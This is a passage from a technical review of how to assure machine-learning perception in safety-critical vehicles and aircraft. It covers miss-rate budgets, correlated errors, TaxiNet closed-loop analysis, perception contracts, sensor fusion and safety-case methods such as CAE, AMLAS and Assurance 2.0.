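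Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it works for any distribution. Pai notes that a normal approximation would need fewer samples; here it would need roughly 7,000. Both figures assume independent images from representative conditions. Twelve images from each of 2,200 approaches would also total about 26,400, but they would provide much less evidence because images from the same approach are not independent.

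### Signs that are hard to see in every image

The 12 images of a sign come from little more than a second of video, so if low sun or dirt hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the others too. Suppose the network misses 1% of signs in all 12 images, and has an independent 9.1% chance of missing each of the other signs in any given image. Its average miss rate per image is 0.1, as required, but the system misses at least 1% of signs, 50 times as many as the budget allows.

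A much better network can have the same problem. If it misses 1% of signs in every image they appear in and makes no other mistakes, its average miss rate is 0.01, a tenth of the permitted value, but the system exceeds its budget by a factor of 50. If the network always misses two signs in 10,000, that uses up the whole budget. Those two signs raise the average miss rate by 0.0002, which a test with a tolerance of 0.012 can't detect.

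This matters even when the network isn't completely blind to a sign. Suppose rain raises the miss rate to 30% on one approach in 20, and the rate on the others is 8.9%, so the average is again 0.1. Even if misses are independent within each approach, the system misses almost ten times as many signs as allowed.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent, as an extreme target shows. If missing a sign were catastrophic and the limit were 10⁻⁹ per flight hour instead of 10⁻³, the budget would shrink by a factor of a million. According to the binomial formula, the network would only have to reduce its miss rate from 12.4% to 1.6%. The formula therefore implies that an eightfold improvement in the network would make the system a million times more reliable, which is not credible without strong evidence that the misses are independent.

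### Does it help that the model only sets requirements?

Pai accepts that successive images are correlated and that the network's answers are therefore not independent, but uses the binomial model only to define the requirements. Testers must verify them with realistic, correlated image sequences, without relying on the model. One of the requirements is the original budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs, so a test of complete approaches would expose a network that misses 1% of signs in every image of an approach.

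This answers the objection only if testers carry out that test. Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, and concludes that any network verified to meet the requirements will meet the budget. That conclusion is trivially true if the requirements include the budget, but false if they include only the limit of 0.1 on missed images, because the networks in the previous examples satisfy that limit and still miss the budget.

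The limit of 0.1 is not necessary either. A sign looks larger as the aircraft approaches, so a network might miss it in the first four images and detect it in the remaining eight. This network would have a miss rate of 33% per image but would still detect every sign. The example also casts doubt on Pai's assumption that the miss rate is the same for every image in the sequence.

A better requirement would separate the two kinds of failure. For example, the engineers could reserve half of the budget for signs that the network misses persistently and half for chance misses. The limit on chance misses would fall only slightly, from 12.4% to about 11.1% per image. Showing that the network persistently misses no more than one sign in 10,000 would be difficult, because 95% confidence requires about 30,000 independent approaches without such a miss.

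A step in EASA's guidance would help with this. After estimating an average failure probability, developers look for parts of the ODD where errors are concentrated, then restrict the system's use there or change its design. In the rain example, they would require a miss rate below 12.4% in rain as well as on average. The binomial calculation would then be valid as long as misses were independent within each condition.

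Testers of this system can also count missed signs directly instead of measuring the miss rate per image. According to the formula for failure-free tests, 14,978 independent approaches without a missed sign would support the budget with 95% confidence, and about 34,500 would support it with 99.9% confidence. With two signs per flight, a fleet could record the smaller number in about 7,500 flights, although repeated approaches to the same sign in the same light would provide less evidence. The recordings can be reused for new versions of the network as long as nobody acted on the warnings.

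The limit of 0.1 is still useful during development. It gives engineers a target before the system exists, and a network that misses far more images at random will fail the final test.

### What Pai changed in the earlier assessment

Dmitriev and colleagues arrived at a less demanding requirement for the network. According to Pai, they allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image and required 5 detections to confirm a sign. They used a Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare events happen in a fixed period, but acknowledged that a binomial distribution would be more precise. A Poisson distribution sets no upper limit on the number of misses, although 12 images can produce at most 12.

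The binomial formula gives a probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ for their values, twice the budget per sign. This equals the budget per flight before it was halved, but Pai doesn't say whether that explains the difference. For a threshold of 5, the highest miss rate that meets the budget is about 0.17. Pai's change therefore matters, but much less than correlation between images, which affects both calculations and can increase the number of missed signs fiftyfold.

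Pai also corrects the fault tree by classing a missing warning as a malfunction, along with a warning that comes when there is no sign. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing warning as equivalent to the loss of the warning function, but a system can be working normally and still fail to warn because the network doesn't recognise the sign. The distinction matters because a self-test can find a dead camera or a crashed computer, while a network that overlooks a sign shows no fault.

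Pai's third change is to move the confirmation step into the perception component. Dmitriev and colleagues had assigned it to the braking controller and called it tracking. With the move, the budget applies to confirmed signs, and one team is responsible for both the network and the threshold.

### Should software have a failure probability?

Pai's fault tree includes a probability of software error. Aviation engineers normally include random hardware failures in their fault trees but leave out software errors, and the main guidelines for aircraft software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. The guidelines instead require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure would have more serious consequences.

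There are good reasons for this practice. Hardware wears out, and engineers can collect statistics on thousands of identical parts, whereas software fails because of mistakes that were there from the beginning. Developers are supposed to find and correct those mistakes, and an accepted failure rate could become an excuse for leaving some of them in. For the most critical functions, testing also couldn't confirm the required rate.

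A trained network doesn't fit this approach well. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the two standards organisations' draft standard for machine learning in aviation, points out that people can't directly understand a network's design or trace it back to what the system needs to do. Developers therefore can't inspect a network for mistakes as they would ordinary code. They also know in advance that some mistakes will remain.

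The presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of errors. These statements are hard to reconcile for a network that may miss one image in ten. One could call the network correct if it meets its statistical requirement, but then its correctness depends on a failure probability.

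Pai's main argument for using such probabilities is that the network's inputs are random. A trained network that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same image, but nobody knows which images it will receive, so its errors still have a long-run frequency, as in the definition of pmi.

The argument shows that the probability exists, but an engineer can still misuse it in a fault tree. Multiplying it by another probability at an AND gate assumes that the two failures are independent. Suppose a pilot overlooks one sign in 1,000 and the warning system misses 2 in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both happen for one sign in 5 million. But if half of the pilot's failures and half of the system's occur in fog, and fog affects 1% of approaches, both happen for about one sign in 200,000, 25 times as often.

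EASA acknowledges that it is difficult to relate probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, it still asks developers to estimate conservatively how often each kind of failure will occur. It warns that error rates derived from a network's general performance are only averages, and that developers who rely on redundant components should check that the components' errors are uncorrelated.

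The case for using a failure probability is strongest where testers can measure it directly, as they can for a rate of one missed sign in 5,000. Without that number, an assessor couldn't tell whether a network with known errors was good enough for the task. For failures that may occur only once in a billion hours, the number would depend almost entirely on assumptions such as independence. EASA said in 2024 that it would at first accept no machine learning at assurance levels A and B, which cover the most critical functions, and the draft standard covers only level C and below.

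In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA (2026) has proposed extending its guidance to advanced automation, including operations where no human user is present. With no pilot watching, a missed sign would no longer count as a minor failure, so the network's error budget would have to be much smaller.

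## Which perception errors lead to harm

An assessor can't treat a misclassification rate as an accident rate. Many errors have no effect, but when a network's output steers or brakes the vehicle, an error can change the vehicle's movement and therefore the next images. The sign detector for taxiing aircraft only warns the pilot, so a missed sign doesn't change what the camera records next.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 33 metres to stop. It starts braking when the network detects an obstacle within 45 metres. At ten images a second, the car moves two metres between images, which gives the network at least five chances to detect the obstacle in time. Missing it at 80 metres is harmless, and so is missing it in the first four images after the 45-metre mark, but the car will hit the obstacle if the network misses it in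 all of the first six.

### When one error makes the next more likely

In a simple model, a vehicle is either centred in its lane, drifting, or out of the lane. While the vehicle is centred, its perception network makes an error with probability p per image, and an error makes the vehicle start to drift. If the network makes another error on the next image, which happens with probability q, the vehicle leaves the lane. Otherwise it returns to the centre. On average, the vehicle leaves its lane after (1 + p)/(pq) images. The table compares three invented networks.

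| Network | Error rate when centred (p) | Error rate when drifting (q) | Average error rate in use | Images until the vehicle leaves its lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 1.0% | 10,100 |
| B | 1% | 20% | 1.2% | 505 |
| C | 5% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 21,000 |

B's average error rate is only slightly higher than A's, but its vehicle leaves the lane 20 times as often. C makes four times as many errors as B but keeps the vehicle in its lane about 40 times as long. On a test set of images from centred vehicles, A and B would rank equal and C would rank last.

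The network's errors also change its operational profile, because they affect which images it receives. On the same road in the same weather, the car is drifting in about 1% of the images that networks A and B receive and 4.8% of those that C receives. Images recorded by a careful human driver would contain too few examples of drifting. Recordings made before a network was retrained can also mislead an assessor, because a network that steers differently will receive each kind of image with a different frequency.

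### From a confusion matrix to a probability of leaving the taxiway

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to use the error rates of a car's perception network to calculate the probability that the car meets a safety requirement. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps a taxiing aircraft follow the centre line.

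1. Divide the aircraft's possible situations into a few states. The study uses five positions (centre, left, far left, right, far right) and three headings (straight, left, right). There are two kinds of violation: being more than 8 metres from the centre line, and pointing more than 35 degrees away from it.
2. Run the network on images whose true state is known, and count how often it reports each state. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix.
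3. Replace the camera and network with these frequencies, and add simple models of the controller and the aircraft. The controller turns left, turns right or goes straight depending on the reported state, and the aircraft moves to a new state.
4. Calculate the probability of a violation with a probabilistic model checker, a program that adds up the probabilities of all the paths leading to one.

If Pₙ(s) is the probability of a violation within n control steps from state s, the model checker computes

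Pₙ(s) = Σ α(s, ŝ) · Pₙ₋₁(next state after s, given the controller's response to ŝ)

where the sum runs over all states ŝ the network might report, and α(s, ŝ) is the probability that it reports ŝ when the true state is s. P is 1 for a violation, and P₀ is 0 for every other state.

For heading, the 11,108 test images gave these frequencies:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Images |
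|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% | 7,035 |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% | 2,101 |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% | 1,972 |

Overall, TaxiNet reported the correct position for 62.4% of the images and the correct heading for 70.0%. For an aircraft that starts on the centre line and heads straight, the published model gives a 0.91% probability of leaving the taxiway within three control steps and a 1.7% probability of turning too far. Both probabilities are very high for aviation, partly because the model is so coarse that one step can move the aircraft from one position category to the next. The model's steps have no specified duration, so the probabilities can't be converted into a rate per flight hour.

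TaxiNet's most common heading error makes further errors more likely. TaxiNet often reports a left heading when the aircraft is going straight, and the controller responds by turning right. The aircraft is then right of the line and heading right, and in that state the probability that TaxiNet reports both position and heading correctly falls from 57% to 34%.

Accuracy is almost as low, at 35%, when the aircraft is left of the line and heading left, but the controller still makes the correct turn 97% of the time because most of the wrong reports lead to the same turn as the correct one. On the right-hand side it makes the correct turn only 76% of the time. As a result, about 99% of the probability of leaving the taxiway within three steps comes from that side. Developers could reduce the risk far more by improving recognition of right headings than by improving average accuracy.

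The calculation assumes that the images for each state are representative and that errors in successive images are independent once the state is known. As with the No Entry signs, low sun that lasts for several images could make a violation much more likely than the model predicts.

### Rejecting doubtful images

While the aircraft is moving, the system could run a local robustness check on each image and accept a report only if the image passes. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention this option but couldn't use an existing check, partly because TaxiNet outputs distances and angles instead of classes. They used 5,554 other images to find patterns of activity inside the network that accompany errors of more than one metre or five degrees.

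The guard rejected 17.9% of the test images. Accuracy on the rest improved modestly, to 65.8% for position and 76% for heading. But over three control steps, the published model with the guard gives a 0.40% probability of leaving the taxiway and a 0.76% probability of turning too far, less than half the original values.

The system takes another picture after each rejection and aborts after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, it would abort about once in 30 million steps, but aborts would probably be much more common because the ten pictures show nearly the same scene.

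### Uncertainty in the error rates

The entries in a confusion matrix are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the probability of a violation. Their tool couldn't get beyond a three-step horizon within two hours, while the model checker handled a horizon about ten times as long in less than 0.1 seconds. To make even the three-step calculation feasible, they left out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet reported a right heading for none of the 2,101 images with a left heading, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.14% with 95% confidence. In the one case where they could include such errors, the result hardly changed.

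Ignoring this uncertainty can make the result wrong. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied emergency braking in the driving simulator CARLA, using a YOLO11 detector and a stationary car as the obstacle. They recorded 181,000 detection results at different distances and divided them into bins. They compared the predictions with 500 simulated approaches, each starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. Of these, 330 ended in a crash.

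A model that used only the observed detection rate in each bin never gave a range that included the true safety probability. The proposed method's range included it for every bin width tested. This method replaces each rate with a confidence interval wide enough that all the intervals hold at once with the chosen overall confidence. For 95% overall confidence with 40 bins, each interval would need 99.875% confidence. The method then widens the intervals further because the detection rate varies within a bin, with a detector working better at the near end than at the far end. Narrower bins need less of this extra widening, but they contain less data, so their confidence intervals are wider to begin with.

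### Perception contracts

Instead of calculating how often errors cause a violation, engineers can specify which errors the controller tolerates. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a perception contract as a set M(x) of permitted outputs for each true state x. It has to meet two conditions within a chosen set of safe states:

- Conformance: in all the environments considered, the network's output in state x belongs to M(x).
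- Correctness: whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, the vehicle's next state is also safe.

In the braking example, when the obstacle is 35 metres away, the contract would permit any distance estimate up to 45 metres. The network could overestimate the distance by up to 10 metres without causing a collision, and the contract would not limit underestimates. A standard accuracy measure would penalise both kinds of error in the same way.

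TaxiNet can't meet a strict contract. In the published model, an aircraft that is far right and heading right has to turn left at once, but the network's estimates lead to a different command 20% of the time. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) assumes the worst about the network's estimates in the same taxiing system and derives the conditions they must meet to keep the aircraft safe.

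Contracts can also help correct errors during operation. Miao and colleagues reverse the contract, so that an estimate gives a set of possible true states, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. They tested this on simulated cruise control in different weather and road conditions. Of 45 scenarios in which the original system had violated safety, the corrected system handled 33 safely, and journeys in those scenarios took 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 to errors outside the contract they had learned from data. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used a similar contract to land a quadcopter safely where a controller without it had failed.

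With a learned contract, the statistical problem becomes showing how often the network's output violates the contract. A more useful version of pmi for closed-loop systems may therefore be the probability that the next output violates the contract. This would exclude errors the controller can tolerate, but the assessor would still need an operational profile that reflects how the vehicle actually drives.

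### Weighting errors by their danger

Developers often compare detectors before they have a controller to test them with. At that stage they can use safety-weighted metrics, which give more weight to errors that are likely to matter. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) scores each detected object by multiplying two numbers. The first is the share of the object, as seen from the car, that the predicted box covers. The second compares the true and predicted distances to the object's nearest points, and falls below 1 only if the prediction is too far away. (The printed formula takes a maximum where it needs a minimum, but the paper's explanation is clear.) If the predicted box fully covers a truck but puts all its nearest points at 22 metres instead of 20, the score is 20/22, or 0.91. If it puts them at 18 metres, the score is 1.

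In simulation, the usual measure, mean average precision, had an absolute correlation of 0.70 with the collision rate. A combined score that includes the safety-weighted part reached 0.93. Liao and colleagues also trained a complete driving model to give more weight to the near side of objects, which reduced its collision rate by nearly 30%.

Developers can use a correlation to choose between detectors, but an assessor can't use it to estimate how many collisions to expect. The weights also depend on assumptions about the vehicle. An error that makes an object seem closer than it is can reasonably be treated as harmless for frontal collisions, but it may make the car brake hard for no reason and be hit from behind. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead measures how much effort the vehicle would need to avoid the collision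 that an error could cause. The paper notes that a real vehicle can compensate for some errors by planning again, which a test on recorded data can't show.

### Do better scores mean fewer collisions?

Some scores computed from recorded data predict driving performance much better than others. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for driving systems tested both on recordings and in the CARLA simulator, where a system's mistakes affect what happens next. The average distance between planned and recorded paths had no significant relationship with the CARLA driving score across seven systems. A newer score that combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the CARLA score across eight systems, compared with 0.45 for its collision component alone.

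Avoiding collisions on recordings may still be relevant to safety. With eight systems, a correlation of 0.45 could easily be due to chance, and all eight scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision component. The CARLA driving score also penalises slow driving. The system with the best collision score came fifth in CARLA, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. They suggest that some of the remaining differences may arise because small deviations build up over a route, as in the three-state example.

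*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) isolates the effect of perception more carefully. In its simulated test, a fixed program steers the car, and only braking depends on the detector. Each method drove 155 routes three times, for 465 runs. The method that uses the planner to decide where the detector should look had 2 preventable collisions. Running the detector at the camera's full resolution resulted in 6, and the other methods had between 5 and 8. If two methods were equally safe, ten collisions would split 2 to 8 or more unevenly about 11% of the time, so the collision counts alone don't establish a difference. The planner-guided method also missed significantly fewer necessary braking episodes than two of the other methods, which is stronger evidence because such episodes are more common.

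Braking couldn't have prevented most collisions on these routes, which limits how well any measure of forward detection can predict the total number of collisions. None of these three studies tests whether pmi or probabilistic robustness predicts collisions. Testing this would require estimating both measures for a set of networks and then running each network in the same closed loop.

### When a second sensor helps

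A second sensor reduces the risk most if it fails under different conditions from the first. If condition k occurs with probability πₖ, the sensors miss an obstacle with probabilities aₖ and bₖ, and their misses are independent within each condition, then

Pr(both miss) = Σ πₖaₖbₖ = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if both sensors tend to do badly in the same conditions. The invented numbers below compare two options for the second sensor, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

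| Condition | Share of use | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Radar misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Clear night | 28% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Fog | 2% | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| Average | | 0.75% | 0.50% | 1% |

Multiplying the average miss rates suggests that the camera and lidar both miss 0.0037% of obstacles. Accounting for fog raises the figure to 0.080%, more than 20 times as high, with almost all of those misses in fog. The camera and radar both miss only 0.0075%, less than a tenth as many, even though the radar alone misses twice as many obstacles as the lidar. The 0.080% figure assumes that the camera and lidar fail independently within fog, so it is probably too low if some fog is thicker than the rest.

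The calculation also assumes that the car brakes if either sensor detects an obstacle. This rule makes false alarms more common, since each sensor can cause one. If the car requires both sensors to agree, false alarms become rarer, but a miss by either sensor causes a failure.

Fog is only one of the conditions that can make several detectors miss the same object. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports this "consensus on non-detection" both in simulation and in a road test at 25 miles per hour in which a person partly blocked the view. Combining detectors gives little protection if they all depend on the same obstructed image.

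In Salako and Muhammad's reference design, a monitor decides whether to allow a planned manoeuvre using the vehicle's state, the proposed path and the tracked positions of relevant objects. If those positions come from the main perception network, the monitor can catch an unsafe path near a detected pedestrian, but it can't catch a path that would hit a pedestrian the network has missed. An independent radar that can trigger braking would cover this case.

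### From the simulator to the road

Engineers can test a car's braking and steering models against measurements on a track. Simulated images are harder to validate, because nobody has a complete list of the details that affect a neural network. Zhao and colleagues note that we still lack rigorous methods for measuring how faithful a simulator is and calculating how much risk any shortfall adds.

An assessor should compare simulated and real error rates separately for each state, especially the states that precede a violation, because a simulator can nearly match the average error rate and still greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose a simulator reproduces the errors of network B from the first table correctly while the vehicle is centred, but the images it generates when the vehicle drifts are too clean, so the error rate there is 5% instead of 20%. The average error rate only falls from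 1.2% to 1.0%, but the predicted number of images before the vehicle leaves its lane rises from 505 to 2,020.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) develop a check of this kind in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They build a model with a range for each error probability, then use data from a new environment to estimate the probability that its error rates fall inside those ranges. In a simulated navigation task, this probability was between 65% and 78% when the environment was unchanged. It was zero in each of ten altered environments, where the success rate had fallen from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%.

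The experiment left out smaller changes, which would be harder to detect. The reported figures are also medians over all states, so a model could pass even if a few states fit badly. For TaxiNet, a median could hide a problem with right headings, which cause most of the risk. The theoretical guarantee applies to the most conservative version of the check, which uses the worst state, but that version needs enough data from every state.

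Road tests can supply some of the missing evidence. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* concludes from two road cases that its simulations accurately reflect real behaviour. Two cases can show that the same kinds of failure occur on the road, but not that they occur as often as in simulation. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) is more systematic, applying the same disturbances to camera and lidar data in recorded datasets, in tests with the vehicle's actual hardware, and in real driving where the disturbed data control the car. This lets testers see where a failure first appears and whether the rest of the vehicle corrects it.

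## Putting the evidence into a safety case

A pmi estimate, a simulation and a road test each support only part of the claim that a vehicle is safe, and each depends on assumptions that the others may not test. A safety case combines them in one argument, so a reviewer who doubts an assumption can see which conclusions depend on it.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and side-claims

Dong and colleagues write their safety case in Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), one of the two most popular notations. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the network misclassifies at most one input in 1,000". Evidence is a record of an action or observation, such as a test report. An argument is the reasoning by which the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, justifies the claim above it. A side-claim is another statement that must be true for the argument to work.

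Suppose a network passes all 2,995 tests in a test report. The formula for failure-free tests then gives a bound of 0.001 on its probability of failure, with 95% confidence. This argument depends on the side-claim that the testers drew the inputs independently from the operational profile. If they took all the images on clear days, the side-claim is false and the bound may be wrong, even though the test report is accurate.

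CAE uses five kinds of argument:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one claim for each component.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent.
- Concretion makes a vague term precise, for example by turning "reliable" into a maximum pmi.
- Calculation derives a value from other values.
- Evidence incorporation connects the lowest claims to the evidence.

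The other popular notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), uses a similar tree but calls claims goals, arguments strategies and items of evidence solutions.

### From "acceptably safe" to a pmi

Dong and colleagues' template starts with a claim that nobody could test directly and makes it more specific at each step:

1. The system is acceptably safe. The template substitutes the claim that the system meets all its safety requirements. The side-claim is that meeting them makes the system safe enough, which holds only if the requirements are well defined, complete and valid under a recognised principle of acceptable risk.
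2. The system meets all its safety requirements. The template separates the quantitative requirements from the qualitative ones and develops only the quantitative branch.
3. The system meets its quantitative requirements. A fault tree divides them among the components. The side-claim is that the fault-tree analysis was thorough enough.
4. The object detector is safe enough. The template replaces this with claims about properties such as reliability and security. The side-claim is that the list of properties is complete.
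5. The object detector is reliable. It has to classify each object correctly, locate it accurately, detect it in time and keep track of it.
6. The classification is reliable. The template turns this into a claim that the pmi is below a required value with a stated confidence.
7. The pmi is below the required value. The supporting claims cover the four steps of the calculation: dividing the inputs into cells, estimating the profile, measuring the error rates and adding them up. The assumptions of the pmi model become side-claims.

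Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is incomplete because it develops the argument for classification but not for location, timing or tracking. A detector that recognised every pedestrian but placed each one two metres too far left could still satisfy the classification argument.

The sixth step also affects which images the profile must describe, because Dong and colleagues count only the image in which an object first comes into view, when it is often small and far away. If each object stays in view for 50 images, first views make up only 2% of a recording. Suppose the network misclassifies 5% of first views and 0.1% of later ones. Its error rate over the whole recording is about 0.2%, but its pmi under this definition is 5%. An assessor who estimated the profile from all the recorded images would therefore support the wrong claim.

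### A branch for one perception function

The underwater vehicle with acoustic guidance had an illustrative budget of one dangerous misclassification per 10,000 objects. The table sets out a branch for the claim that its classifier meets this budget with 95% confidence. The evidence and observations are invented, but most of the assumptions come from Dong and colleagues' model.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Observation that would defeat it |
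|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded images represent the vehicle's first views of objects | First views from 60 missions at ten sites | Future missions have a similar mix of sites and water conditions | The water is murky on 15% of new missions, compared with 3% of recorded ones |
| Each test region has one true label | Measured distances between images with different labels | New data won't contain a closer pair | A gas canister and an oil barrel look almost identical in poor light |
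| The local error rates apply in use | Tests on thousands of altered versions of each image | The alterations resemble natural variation | Drifting particles cause more errors than the artificial noise did |
| The weighted total gives a valid upper bound | The calculation and a review of its code | The weights count each condition once, and estimation errors are independent | The error rate on separate labelled images is clearly above the bound |
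| The results apply to the network on the vehicle | Records of software versions | Converting the network for the vehicle's computer doesn't change its answers | The converted network labels some recorded images differently |
| The vehicle stays within the assessed profile | Logs from monitors of the water and the images | The monitors notice important changes in time | The vehicle completes a mission in unfamiliar conditions without an alarm |

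Contradicting a bound can take much less data than supporting it. An assessor needs 29,956 failure-free tests to support a bound of one in 10,000 directly with 95% confidence. But if the pmi is within the bound, the chance of three or more dangerous errors in 3,000 independent tests is at most 0.4%. An assessor with only 3,000 labelled images can therefore check whether they contradict the bound.

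Such a check has already contradicted the bounds in Dong and colleagues' practice problems, so anyone who uses the method in a safety case has to explain why this won't happen with their own network.

### The York method

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, sets out a method that covers more of a network's development. AMLAS has six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements, managing data, training the network, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has a GSN template that developers fill in with their own evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a stop-sign detector. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to an emergency braking system for pedestrians and counts 34 items of evidence that the process produces.

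The stop-sign example starts with the number of signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles and the number it is likely to meet. Paterson and colleagues then consider braking distances and the camera's frame rate, and arrive at three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of images, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

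Paterson and colleagues then translate these requirements into a single target for developers, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Average precision for one type of sign is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of signs that are detected). They say developers must show that meeting the target satisfies all three original requirements, but a detector can meet the target and still fail the first requirement, which allows it to miss only 5% of signs. For example, a detector that makes no false detections and finds 92% of the signs has an average precision of 0.92 but misses 8% of them.

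The detector must also reach the target across a range of conditions: four levels of rain, four of fog, four categories of glare, three of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 5% of signs in each combination would take 59 images per combination, or about 102,000 in total, even if it never missed a sign. Some combinations can't occur, and Paterson and colleagues require data only for viable ones.

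AMLAS requires the data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Relevant data resemble what the system will meet in use, while balanced data include enough examples of each category. In the example, developers collect equal numbers of images of every road sign, which is sensible for training but doesn't match how often each sign appears on the road. Verification data don't have to be balanced or complete, and Paterson and colleagues expect them to over-represent difficult cases. The error rate on such data is not a pmi unless the assessor weights the results by the operational profile.

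For some conditions, developers can test up to a limit instead of estimating how often the condition occurs. In an illustrative example, the detector meets its target until simulated fog reaches a level of 0.5. If fog in the ODD never gets that thick, the detector will meet its target in fog, however common fog is. But it will still make some errors, and the assessor needs the operational profile to estimate how many.

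Paterson and colleagues criticise Dong and colleagues' template for not explaining how to connect the safety case to network development. AMLAS does explain this, but Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question. A developer could combine the template with AMLAS by using AMLAS to organise the work and including a pmi limit as one of the requirements.

### Recording doubts and answering them

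AMLAS sets out what evidence developers should produce, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, concentrate on how the resulting argument could be wrong. They call a reason for doubting a claim a defeater, which can be a weakness in the supporting evidence or evidence that contradicts the claim. The people who write the case must search for and record defeaters. They can then show that a defeater is unfounded, change the system or the argument, or accept it openly as a residual doubt.

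Bloomfield and Rushby also want every step to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. The step from the three stop-sign requirements to a target of 0.90 is not deductive, and the detector that finds 92% of signs is a defeater. Developers could answer it by adding a separate limit on missed signs.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a report that a system passed N tests. Even an unreliable system will eventually pass that many if testers ignore the failures along the way. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore change the claim to "the system passed N successive tests, with no other failures observed". They then ask how testers decided whether each result was correct. Evidence for that procedure may have no value if it comes from an older version of the system with different requirements.

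To judge evidence, they ask how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely if the claim were false. One measure of the difference is

(P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)) / (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false))

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence and 0 for evidence that makes no difference. Suppose a good network fails on one input in 10,000 and a bad one on slightly more than one in 1,000. The good network has a 74% chance of passing 2,995 representative tests, and the bad one has a 5% chance. The measure is then (0.74 − 0.05)/(0.74 + 0.05) = 0.87. But if the bad network's extra failures all occur in fog and testers use only clear-day images, both networks are equally likely to pass and the measure is 0.

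People who build a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. The countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

### Does a safety claim need a probability?

Dong and colleagues argue that claims about machine learning must be probabilistic because of its uncertainties. Developers expect a perception network to make some mistakes, so they can claim only that dangerous ones are rare enough, which requires a figure for how often they occur.

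Herd and colleagues object to extending this to the whole system. They consider it infeasible and error-prone to model every component and dependency statistically, and note that industry neither has nor requires such complete evidence. Their contracts for individual components can instead rest on statistics, conventional safety analysis or qualitative reasoning.

These views are largely compatible, since Dong and colleagues also leave room for qualitative requirements. Some claims don't need a probability. For example, a software record can show which version of the network is on the vehicle. But qualitative reasoning can't replace a number that a calculation uses. The underwater vehicle's budget of one error in 10,000 objects assumes that acoustic guidance prevents the consequences of 99 in 100 dangerous errors. If the guidance prevents only 90 in 100, the budget shrinks to one error in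 100,000 objects. An assessor can't determine which budget to use from an expert's opinion that the guidance is "highly effective".

Deciding whether to put a number on confidence in the argument itself is harder. If an assessor is 98% sure of each of the six sub-claims in the table, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.98⁶, or 89%. Without assuming independence, it is at least 88%, because the chance that at least one is false is no more than six times 2%, or 12%. To be 95% sure of the whole branch, again assuming independence, the assessor would need to be more than 99% sure of each sub-claim.

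Such percentages are hard to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review by Graydon and Holloway of 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments, all of which could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer ratings such as low, medium and high. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) endorses the view that no single measurement can express confidence in a case.

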